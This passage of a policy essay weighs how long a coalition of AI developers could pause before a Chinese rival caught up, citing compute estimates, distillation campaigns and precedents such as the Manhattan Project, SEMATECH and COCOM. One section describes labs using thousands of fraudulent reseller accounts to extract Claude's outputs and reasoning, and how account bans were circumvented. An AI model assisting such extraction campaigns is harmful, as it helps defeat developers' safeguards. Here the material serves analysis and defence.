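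Release dates probably understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for this, raising Epoch's estimate of the lead from seven months to nine. The gap also varies with when each side releases its models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, topped a coding leaderboard in July, but by late November its successor scored 47 on a different index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's newest model.

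Most estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A coalition that plans to wait needs to know how long the rival would take to match today's best American model. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually quote the first figure because the second requires a forecast. The two can differ a lot. In Gan's model, the rival took 12 months to close a six-month lead after the leader halted.

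Bauschard objects that "lead" means little until someone names the ability being compared. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more factories and hospitals. For a coalition worried about domination and disaster, skill at hacking and AI research matters more than an average score. A joint American and British government assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking and related skills, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States in autonomous coding, the skill an AI most needs to help build its successor.

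### The gap in computing power

The difference in computing power is much larger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States will have about 11 times as much as China's whole AI sector if the US government tightens its controls.

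Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, but Colossus 2 is growing too.

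Working largely from satellite images, Epoch's researchers measured the cooling equipment to find how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much electricity the chips could use. They checked this power figure against the site's substation and backup generators, and estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that China has enough electricity but too few chips. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese site using Huawei chips would have only about 40% of the computing capacity of an Nvidia site with the same power supply.

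Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 mainly shows how much computing power each country can put in one place, which is a poor guide to a country's total. Horinger has less than 2% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP estimates China can currently use, counting domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*).

IFP calculates from past progress that a 16-to-1 advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. The lead is only that long because each step in capability requires several times as much computing power as the one before. IFP also calculates that distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the original 13-month lead if all four contribute equally. American labs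 that gave up half their computing power would then lose about three months of that lead.

### Spending six months of a nine-month lead

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coalition is nine months ahead of a rival, where a month of progress is what the coalition normally achieves in a month. Its members stop increasing capability for six months. The rival continues at the coalition's normal speed and gains an extra month of progress every three months by copying. During the delay, the rival gains six months through its own work and two through copying, so the lead shrinks to 9 − 6 − 2 = 1 month.

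The longest the members could delay without falling behind is 9 ÷ (1 + ⅓) = 6.75 months. If they had started seven months ahead, the six-month delay would have put the rival a month ahead. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and keeps the nine-month lead and six-month delay.

| What changes | Rival's own progress | Gain from copying or theft | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 2 months | 1 month |
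| Members prevent all copying | 6 months | 0 | 3 months |
| Export controls slow the rival's own work by a quarter | 4.5 months | 2 months | 2.5 months |
| Both of these | 4.5 months | 0 | 4.5 months |
| Smuggled chips speed up the rival's own work by a sixth | 7 months | 2 months | None |
| The rival steals research worth three months | 6 months | 5 months | Rival leads by 2 months |

The example may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the rival would match the coalition's normal speed without copying. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save effort and would slow down if the leader did. If a third of the rival's normal speed comes from copying, and the members' pause leaves it nothing new to copy, the rival advances only four months during the delay, and the lead is five months instead of one.

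The rival would probably end up between these results. It could still learn from models the members built before the pause, though in Gan's model this becomes less useful as the gap closes. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the fairly steady lag since early 2025 is a sign of copying, because independent research would not follow American releases so regularly. But the lag could also stay steady if both countries were adding computing power at similar rates.

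Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. At the example's rate of copying, the members could delay for at most 9 to 18 months without falling behind. If copying stopped completely, they could delay for 12 to 24 months, which is about the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but doing so would use up their entire lead.

Few officials would agree to that. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States should be before it slows down, and nobody had a clear answer beyond "the larger, the better". Qian thinks this comes more from anxiety than from measurement, since people treat China's ambitions as achievements and worry about advantages that do little for its best models. People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same number. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and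 that every month counts. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already big enough for reasonable precautions.

### How distillation shrinks the lead

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model, Claude, through more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

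Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs bought access from resellers that spread requests across large networks of accounts. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The labs concentrated on coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produced material for teaching another model to reason. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

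That speed is good evidence that MiniMax valued the newest American model. The message counts don't show how many months any lab gained, but other evidence suggests that distillation works. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% (Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*). Chhabra thinks the American lead would be closer to 18 months without distillation. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double.

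The campaigns grew during the year. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months. That month, three American security agencies warned that distillation was happening at "an industrial scale", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models (ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*). The ministry also called distillation a common practice and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly (KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)).

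Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try harder to detect copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these defences. Developers who use Claude to write software must be able to see the code it writes and the actions it takes, so a competitor can copy both without seeing its reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers also buy logs of other people's conversations with American models. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone probably won't remove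 the incentive to distil.

Companies could also hold finished models back for longer. ChinaTalk estimates that if copying is worth about six months to Chinese labs, delaying each American release by six months would deprive them of about six months of new material to copy, so the gap might hardly change. American companies would gain time to test their models while losing little of their lead. But the delay would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, where a new model can help build the next one before its release.

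### Open weights and theft

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so China doesn't get those models directly through open weights, but open weights do help one Chinese lab's gains spread to others. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, the rest can freely distil from that developer. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models private, which would slow this spread.

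Theft is potentially the most damaging kind of diffusion. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months covers distillation, which produces an imitation, but a thief who took the weights of the best American model could use the model itself. American companies have invested heavily in protecting weights, and CNAS notes that distillation gets around those protections because it needs only a model's answers. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model widely and to train a better one.

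### Chips that get through

Anthropic's evidence of smuggling includes a federal case against a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Financial Times, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but as of May the Senate had not passed the bill.

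IFP expects China's rented capacity to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, out of a Chinese total of 8.8 million. If China lost all its rented capacity, that total would fall by about a third. At a little over three months per doubling, this would add slightly less than two months to the American lead. The effect could be larger, because Chinese companies use rented chips to train their best models.

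Legal sales could matter as much. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that the Trump administration has been open to selling H200s, but that Beijing has avoided them to build up its own industry. Each new control carries a risk for Washington, because China can retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons makers need.

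The evidence that export controls work is fairly strong. Executives at top Chinese labs say a shortage of chips is a main constraint, and they blame the controls for it. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

### A race without a finish line

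Some critics think developers shouldn't rely on a lead, because knowledge leaks and the leader never conclusively wins. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage. In such a contest, a coalition that used its lead to make one generation of AI safe would have less time for the next. Gan's results are consistent with this, since a pause by the leader did little good if the rival's dangerous project continued afterwards.

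The usual reply is that computing power is much harder to copy than knowledge. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a lab that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader moved further ahead. Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese labs focus far more than American ones on doing more with fewer chips. But American labs can adopt the same methods and have more chips to run them on.

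If the lead comes mainly from computing power, a coalition that loses it during a pause might be able to regain it. Members that stopped training stronger models but kept buying chips would still have more computing power when they resumed, and could move ahead again. This becomes less likely as AI does more of the research, because a rival that had caught up during the pause would have equally good models to help build the next generation, though fewer chips to run them on.

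A rival that relies on copying may also find it hard to take the lead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI lab from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation could help the lab catch up with its competitors but not pass them, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. That limit would make a hostile actor less likely to take the lead while the coalition waits. But if American companies succeed in stopping distillation, more Chinese labs may follow ByteDance and learn to advance on their own. The coalition's lead could then grow for a year or two but become harder to defend later.

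### Measuring what copying is worth

The most useful measurement would be how fast Chinese labs advance when they can't learn from American models. In the worked example, a six-month delay left the coalition with a one-month lead if the rival could match the coalition's normal speed on its own, and a five-month lead if a third of that speed came from copying that stopped. Current estimates of the gap cannot distinguish these cases.

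Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026, and the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. By late November, the Chinese company Zhipu had reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips and DeepSeek was struggling with hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reported that the gap could grow to nine months.

Evaluators could track this through 2027 by testing each new Chinese model on secret questions and comparing it with American models by the date each finished training. If the gap grew from about seven months towards the 13 that IFP expects without distillation, Chinese progress would have depended heavily on copying, and each month of pause would shorten the coalition's lead by less than a month. If the gap stayed the same despite evidence that the defences against distillation were working, each month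 of pause would probably shorten the lead by a full month.

Because the new defences and the new rental rules arrived together, evaluators would also need to compare individual labs to separate the effects of the two. ByteDance had already stopped distilling outside models, so the defences should hurt it less than labs that still depended on Claude. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, so the rental rules should hurt it less than labs that train on Nvidia chips abroad.

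## What earlier joint programmes show about speed, secrecy and cohesion

A coalition can lose its lead through leaks and quarrels as well as delay. Governments and companies have pooled work on valuable technologies before, and the closest precedent is the atomic bomb. Britain and the United States feared that Nazi Germany would build it first, so they combined much of their work and succeeded before Germany did. They also let a Soviet spy into the laboratory that designed the bomb, and their partnership broke up within a year of victory.

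### The MAUD report

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, spent the next year checking the idea. In July 1941 it reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

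American scientists were also studying uranium, but mainly as a source of power, and the official in charge of their work locked the British findings in his safe. Mark Oliphant, a member of the committee, learned of this when he flew to the United States in August 1941, and he took the case to leading American physicists. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, briefed President Roosevelt with figures from the British report, and Roosevelt approved a much larger effort. Aschenbrenner cites the earlier delay as evidence that governments start slowly.

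The committee was wrong about the details. The Hiroshima bomb contained more than five times as much uranium as the committee had estimated, and was ready a year and a half later than it had predicted. But the report persuaded people with far greater resources that they could build a bomb during the war. Nobody can know how much time this saved. Without the report, the attack on Pearl Harbor two months later might still have pushed the Americans into a crash programme, or they might have left the bomb until after the war. Whatever time the report saved came from sharing a conclusion, before the two countries had combined any of their work.

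### Breakdown and the Quebec Agreement

Two days after that briefing, Roosevelt wrote to Churchill to suggest that the two countries coordinate their work or even do it jointly. Britain was ahead at the time, and its ministers were slow to respond. They doubted that the Americans could keep a secret, and they wanted to control a weapon they thought they could build themselves.

By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British in work on the atomic bomb. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, told Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should merge its project with the American one while it still had something to offer. But the Americans now had less reason to agree. The US Army was taking charge, and American officials suspected that Britain wanted their knowledge for its nuclear industry after the war, partly because the head of the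 British project came from the chemical company ICI. In January 1943 they limited the exchange to information that Britain could use during the war, which excluded bomb design and some of the methods for producing the explosive material. A British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal, which depended on American supplies, almost stopped work.

The same problem arises in Stafford and Trager's model, where a leader that is far enough ahead has no reason to share with the laggard. Britain's alternative was to build a bomb alone. Its officials calculated that this would take about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably not produce a weapon in time to affect the war in Europe.

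Churchill pressed Roosevelt personally until the two leaders signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without the other's consent. The American president would decide how far Britain could exploit the work commercially after the war, which addressed the suspicion that Britain wanted the research for its industry. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the joint effort.

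The wider alliance did more to bring about the agreement than the needs of the project did. The American scientific leaders thought a few British physicists would be useful, but they could have carried on without them. Roosevelt, however, was fighting a war alongside Churchill and had already promised him cooperation. Two AI companies, or two governments with a looser friendship, may not have a relationship like this to keep them cooperating once the stronger partner no longer needs the weaker one.

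### The British at Los Alamos

James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, led the British mission. It sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, and a larger group to work on separating uranium at Berkeley. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, so the British added almost nothing to its workforce, but several had rare knowledge. Peierls led a group working on the theory of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. James Tuck suggested using shaped charges to focus the blast, and William Penney calculated the damage the bomb would do.

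Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, thought the division's work would have been much less effective without the British and the final weapon probably less efficient. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called their help useful but not vital, but he also believed that without Britain's continuing interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. Groves's two judgements are compatible if Britain mattered most at the start, when it prompted the Americans to act.

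This merger avoided the slow decisions that critics of a coalition expect. British scientists joined American teams as individuals and took orders from American managers. Groves kept them away from the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. The partners had to agree on whether to use the bomb and whom to tell about it, but not on how to build it. On 4 July 1945, Britain consented to the bomb's use against Japan, and obtaining that consent caused no delay. The merger is therefore good evidence that a large project can absorb a small partner quickly, but much weaker evidence about Forethought's proposal, in which nine governments would vote on when to release a model.

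### After the German threat disappeared

Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a crash programme, and its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. For more than two years, the Allies raced against Germany without knowing this. In November 1944, an American intelligence team captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was years behind.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British mission, joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. He left Los Alamos in December 1944 and is usually described as the only scientist who quit on grounds of conscience. In an essay four decades later, he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. He also remembered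 Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat is the only source for that remark.

The project did not slow down when its leaders discovered that they were far ahead of the rival that had justified the race. They hurried to test a bomb before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam, and they exploded one on 16 July 1945, the day before the conference opened. This suggests that a coalition may not relax once it is safely ahead. The war with Japan weakens the comparison, because it was killing people every month and gave the Allies a separate reason to hurry. But new reasons to hurry tend to arise. By 1945, for example, the project had cost almost $2 billion, which its managers would have to justify to Congress.

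### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. Peierls recruited him to the British bomb project in 1941, and within months he was passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. He went to New York with the British mission in December 1943 and to Los Alamos the following August. British security officers had an old report of his politics but discounted it, and Groves accepted their assurance that they had investigated him. In 1945 Fuchs gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, nearly copied it.

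Most estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union fall between one and two years. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that he and three other spies had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, also estimates one to two years. Another historian, Alexei Kojevnikov, thinks the main benefit was that Soviet scientists could skip some of the dangerous experiments that measured how much material a bomb needed. The lower estimates are plausible because a bomb design is useless without plutonium, and the first Soviet reactor for producing it in quantity started only in June 1948.

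Uranium was also scarce, and the partners tried together to keep it from other countries. In June 1944 they set up a trust to buy up the world's known supplies, especially the rich ore of the Belgian Congo. Groves thought a shortage of good ore might hold the Soviet Union back for as long as 20 years. But Soviet teams then found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in defeated Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, estimated that this saved about a year, which is roughly the low estimate of the time saved by the most damaging spy of the war. The Soviets also found new mines in eastern Europe and Central Asia.

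The American lead over the Soviet Union was a little over four years. If Fuchs saved the Soviet Union one or two years, the lead would otherwise have been between five and six. The partnership lengthened the lead only if it brought the American bomb forward by more than it brought the Soviet bomb forward. Given that estimate for Fuchs, the British would have had to save the Americans more than a year, which is possible but hard to believe for anyone who thinks Pearl Harbor would have started a crash programme anyway.

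That calculation blames the partnership for too much. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two Americans at Los Alamos, also gave the Soviet Union information about implosion, so an all-American project would have leaked too. Hall's account was less complete than Fuchs's, and the partnership is responsible only for what Fuchs added. The calculation also treats the dates of the American and Soviet bombs as independent. Stalin made the bomb an overriding priority only after Hiroshima, so a later American success would probably have delayed the Soviet one.

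A coalition that screens its staff for sympathy with its current rival may miss people who sympathise with a future one. In 1943 the atomic partners were racing Germany, whose spies learned very little about the project. The secrets went to the Soviet Union, a wartime ally outside the partnership that became the main rival after the war.

### The break of 1946 and the return of 1958

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed to continue their atomic cooperation after the war. Roosevelt died the next April, and his staff had misfiled the American copy of the agreement. Most members of Congress had never heard of it or of the Quebec Agreement. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the British physicist Alan Nunn May soon confessed to giving it atomic secrets. That August Truman signed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing most atomic information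 with any foreign country, including Britain. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later said he would have written it differently if he had known what Roosevelt had promised.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. A year later, it gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb and let the Americans have more of the Congo's uranium, in return for a limited exchange of information. The promise of mutual consent, which Aschenbrenner admires as a check on American power, lasted less than four and a half years.

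Britain left the partnership knowing many of its secrets. Penney led the British programme, which drew heavily on what he and others had learned at Los Alamos and tested a bomb on 3 October 1952. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb a month later. In 1949 the two governments had discussed combining their programmes, but Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended the talks. Full cooperation returned only with the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958, after Britain had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had alarmed Washington.

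Shutting Britain out also led it to take safety risks to catch up, even though it was an ally. To make material for the hydrogen bomb quickly enough to impress the Americans, managers at Windscale, in north-west England, ran the reactors harder and loaded them with cartridges that left a thinner margin against overheating. In October 1957 one reactor caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. The race was only part of the cause, since faulty instruments and a poorly understood maintenance procedure also contributed.

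The partnership broke down more because its promises were secret and depended on two leaders than because the partners distrusted each other's aims. A treaty ratified by Congress would have been harder to forget, but it would also have revealed the project to the Soviet Union. The secrecy that protected the work therefore weakened the partnership.

### Why allies leave the work to the largest member

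Economists expect partnerships to fail in another way, through members who let others do the work. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) point out in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that an army which deters a common enemy protects every ally, including those who did not pay for it. Each country therefore adds to the common defence only until the next unit would cost more than it is worth to that country alone.

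They imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In an example with invented numbers, each unit of defence costs 4. When the allies have x units in total, the next unit is worth 10 − x to Big Atlantis and half as much to Little Atlantis. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 6 units and Little Atlantis 2. As allies, Big Atlantis still buys 6, but another unit is then worth only 2 to Little Atlantis, so it buys none and Big Atlantis pays for all the defence. The alliance also has too little defence, because the two countries' combined gain would be greatest at about 7.3 units.

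The imbalance is less extreme once the model accounts for heavy defence spending leaving a country less for everything else. It shrinks further when a country's forces also bring it some private benefit, as Portugal's army did by fighting an independence movement in Angola as well as serving NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser conclude, oddly, that an alliance whose members distrust one another may have larger forces than a friendly one, because each member arms partly for its own reasons.

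They tested the theory on 14 NATO members in 1964. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, from 9% in the United States down to 1.7% in Luxembourg. The correlation between countries' rank by size of economy and their rank by share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Chance alone would produce a correlation that high less than 5% of the time. Portugal spent 7.7% despite having the second-smallest economy, and excluding it raises the correlation to about 0.73.

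The wartime atomic bomb project doesn't fit the simple version of the free-riding theory. The United States paid nearly all the cost, but Britain wanted a larger part in the work, and for most of 1943 the Americans refused. Olson and Zeckhauser allow for this, since they expect free-riding to disappear in all-out war, when a country wants as much defence as it can get. They point out that Britain kept up its own war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American strength grew.

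After the war, American nuclear weapons already gave Britain some protection, so the simple theory predicts that it would have saved its money. It built a bomb anyway for private benefits, because it feared that the United States would return to isolation and that Britain would lose its standing as a great power. The McMahon Act, which restricted the sharing of American nuclear information, also showed that an ally can withhold knowledge more easily than the protection of deterrence.

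The theory implies that a coalition of AI developers, left to itself, would neglect safety research and duplicate work on capability. Everyone gains when a developer avoids a disaster, so members will be tempted to leave safety research to the largest of them. A more capable system mainly benefits its owner, so each member will want its own. Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy is to divide the cost of each addition to the shared work in proportion to what each member gains from it, and an industrial consortium tried something similar.

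### SEMATECH

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers that were losing ground to Japanese competitors formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. The Defense Department paid roughly half of its budget of about $200 million a year. The members, including direct competitors such as Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, sent about 220 engineers to a shared laboratory in Texas for six months to two and a half years. The engineers worked on improving the methods and machines that every chipmaker used. The member companies did not design or sell chips together. The consortium turned away Japanese-owned applicants, so it was a coalition in the sense used here.

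Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe two things such a consortium could do. It could commit members to research that each would otherwise leave to the others, which should raise their total research spending. Or it could save them from doing the same research 14 times, which should lower it.

Irwin and Klenow compared 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each company's past research spending, its age and the general conditions of each year. Membership lowered research spending by about 1.4% of sales. Members in the sample sold $20.7 billion worth of chips in 1991, so the reduction was about $300 million a year. Irwin and Klenow take this as support for the second explanation. However, the sample contained only six of the 14 members, and the estimates of the effect on productivity were too imprecise to show whether members got as much from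 the smaller budgets.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) found substantial errors in the reported results. After they corrected these and added more companies and years, the estimates varied considerably with the method and sample. They still think SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they say the cause can't be inferred from the reduction. If little of their knowledge would have reached competitors anyway, companies that agree on a joint budget to stop free-riding may still spend less in total.

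Flamm and Wang put more weight on the fact that the members kept paying after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. Competing companies can evidently find limited cooperation worth their own money. It is much less clear whether this cooperation also helped them overtake Japan. American chipmakers did recover, but the dollar had fallen, the US government had negotiated a trade agreement with Japan, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, where American companies were strong.

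SEMATECH dealt with free-riding by charging each member 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million paid 2%, and one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Small members paid more relative to their size, the reverse of the pattern that Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO. Many small companies stayed out and waited. SEMATECH at first barred equipment makers from selling machines developed with its help to non-members for a year, but it dropped the rule in 1991 after non-members protested.

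SEMATECH's cohesion was moderate. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had moved from developing manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers. It admitted foreign companies in the later 1990s, and by 1999 it had reorganised as International SEMATECH. The first foreign members were European, South Korean and Taiwanese companies, and they included none of the Japanese rivals that SEMATECH had been founded to beat.

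If joint research avoids duplicated effort, members of a coalition in a dangerous race could spend the saving on safety, but they could as easily spend it on speed or keep it as profit. Irwin and Klenow found signs that profits rose among members of the research consortium they studied.

### Japanese research consortia

SEMATECH partly imitated Japanese consortia, which provide the best statistical evidence because there were so many of them. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. They counted each company's patents in the consortium's technology before, during and after the project, and compared members with similar companies that had not joined.

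Members of research consortia did better, but the gain was only about 5% in the strictest comparison. A consortium's design mattered more than its budget. Consortia worked best when members had expertise in similar technologies and when the research was basic rather than close to a product. They seemed to work less well among companies competing in the same markets, though this result was weaker and disappeared in some tests.

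The timing of the patents suggests that members held back ideas. Their patenting advantage over non-members shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when most consortia were ending, and then grew again. Many consortia had to own the patents from joint work, so a company with a good idea gained by waiting until the project ended to file for a patent. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that many did. They also learned from interviews that companies often ran private research programmes alongside the joint one when they expected a technology to make money.

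*Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that firms that often joined consortia increased their research spending, the opposite of the result for SEMATECH. Joining a consortium can therefore raise or lower a firm's research spending.

Leading AI companies have similar expertise, which favours cooperation, but they sell to the same customers and their research is close to the market, which works against it. The Japanese evidence suggests that they would share basic research on safety more readily than methods for training better models. It also suggests that an inspector should not take a joint project's published output as a measure of what its members know.

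### COCOM and the propeller machines

COCOM, the committee through which Western governments agreed on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc, was the longest trial of joint denial, running from 1950 to 1994. By 1987 it had seventeen members: the United States, fifteen NATO allies and Japan (Conboy, 1987, *Is Tokyo Fulfilling Lenin's Prediction?*). The members agreed on common lists of goods, but each government licensed its own exporters and punished its own offenders.

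In the early 1980s, a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB wanted machines that could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter and harder to find. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold it four for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. According to King's College London, Japan's trade ministry was told that the machines were a different model, which the rules allowed, and were meant for a civilian plant. Kongsberg, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied computer equipment for the machines.

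Lawyers hired by Toshiba found that Toshiba Machine's top management had authorised the sale, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Their report described disguised machine tools, silenced whistleblowers and burned records, according to Time. COCOM's checks did not catch the sale. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to the committee about it in late 1985, but the Japanese government at first believed the company's denials.

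It is uncertain how much the Soviet navy gained from Toshiba's machines. American defence officials first said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter, but American authorities later gave conflicting accounts of whether the submarines became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Toshiba claimed that a French company might have sold the Soviet Union similar machines first. American officials replied that the submarines had become silent only after the Japanese sale, the Los Angeles Times reported.

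The seller kept all the profit while its country's allies shared the harm. Conboy, who wanted a firm response, estimated that improving its submarine detection would cost the United States several billion dollars, more than a hundred times the value of the contract. Restraint in trade is a common good like defence, so Olson and Zeckhauser's theory predicts that the member with most at stake will do most of the policing, as the United States did here. Congress debated a ban of two to five years on Toshiba's products, and Japan's trade minister made an emergency trip to Washington to calm lawmakers, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

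But the theory treats each country as a single actor, and here a company deceived its own government. A coalition of states has to control its members' companies as well as their policies, and this is also true of today's controls on AI chips.

The breach damaged the alliance but did not break it. A paper in the CIA's archive records that the American government worked with Japan and Norway to tighten their controls, and argues that automatic sanctions would have made such cooperation harder. The breach also doesn't prove that COCOM failed, because the Soviet Union had to use an elaborate deception to get the machines, and any sales that COCOM prevented would not have caused a scandal to study.

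### How much a handful of cases can carry

The atomic partnership, SEMATECH, the Japanese consortia and COCOM differ in almost everything that matters to the argument. Only the atomic partnership was a race to build a new weapon. The industrial consortia had little to fear from a leak beyond lost profits, and COCOM did not develop technology. Members of the four programmes did not expect that a mistake in their own work might kill everyone. Physicists on the bomb project came closest in 1942, when they considered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it almost certainly could not.

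Counting breaches in these programmes can't show how common they are in joint programmes generally. Two of the four programmes suffered a serious breach, if the Japanese consortia count as one. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of serious breaches would run from about 7% to 93%. They are not a random sample, since a spy ring or a scandal is one reason people remember a programme.

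Even as a single case, the Manhattan Project shows that allies working together can be fast enough to win a race, and that a project racing a hostile power can continue after that power drops out. The cases don't show how often either happens. They also don't compare a joint programme with the same countries working separately, which is the comparison that matters most. Only the Japanese study comes near it, and the 5% gain it found was in patents, among companies that faced no deadline or enemy.

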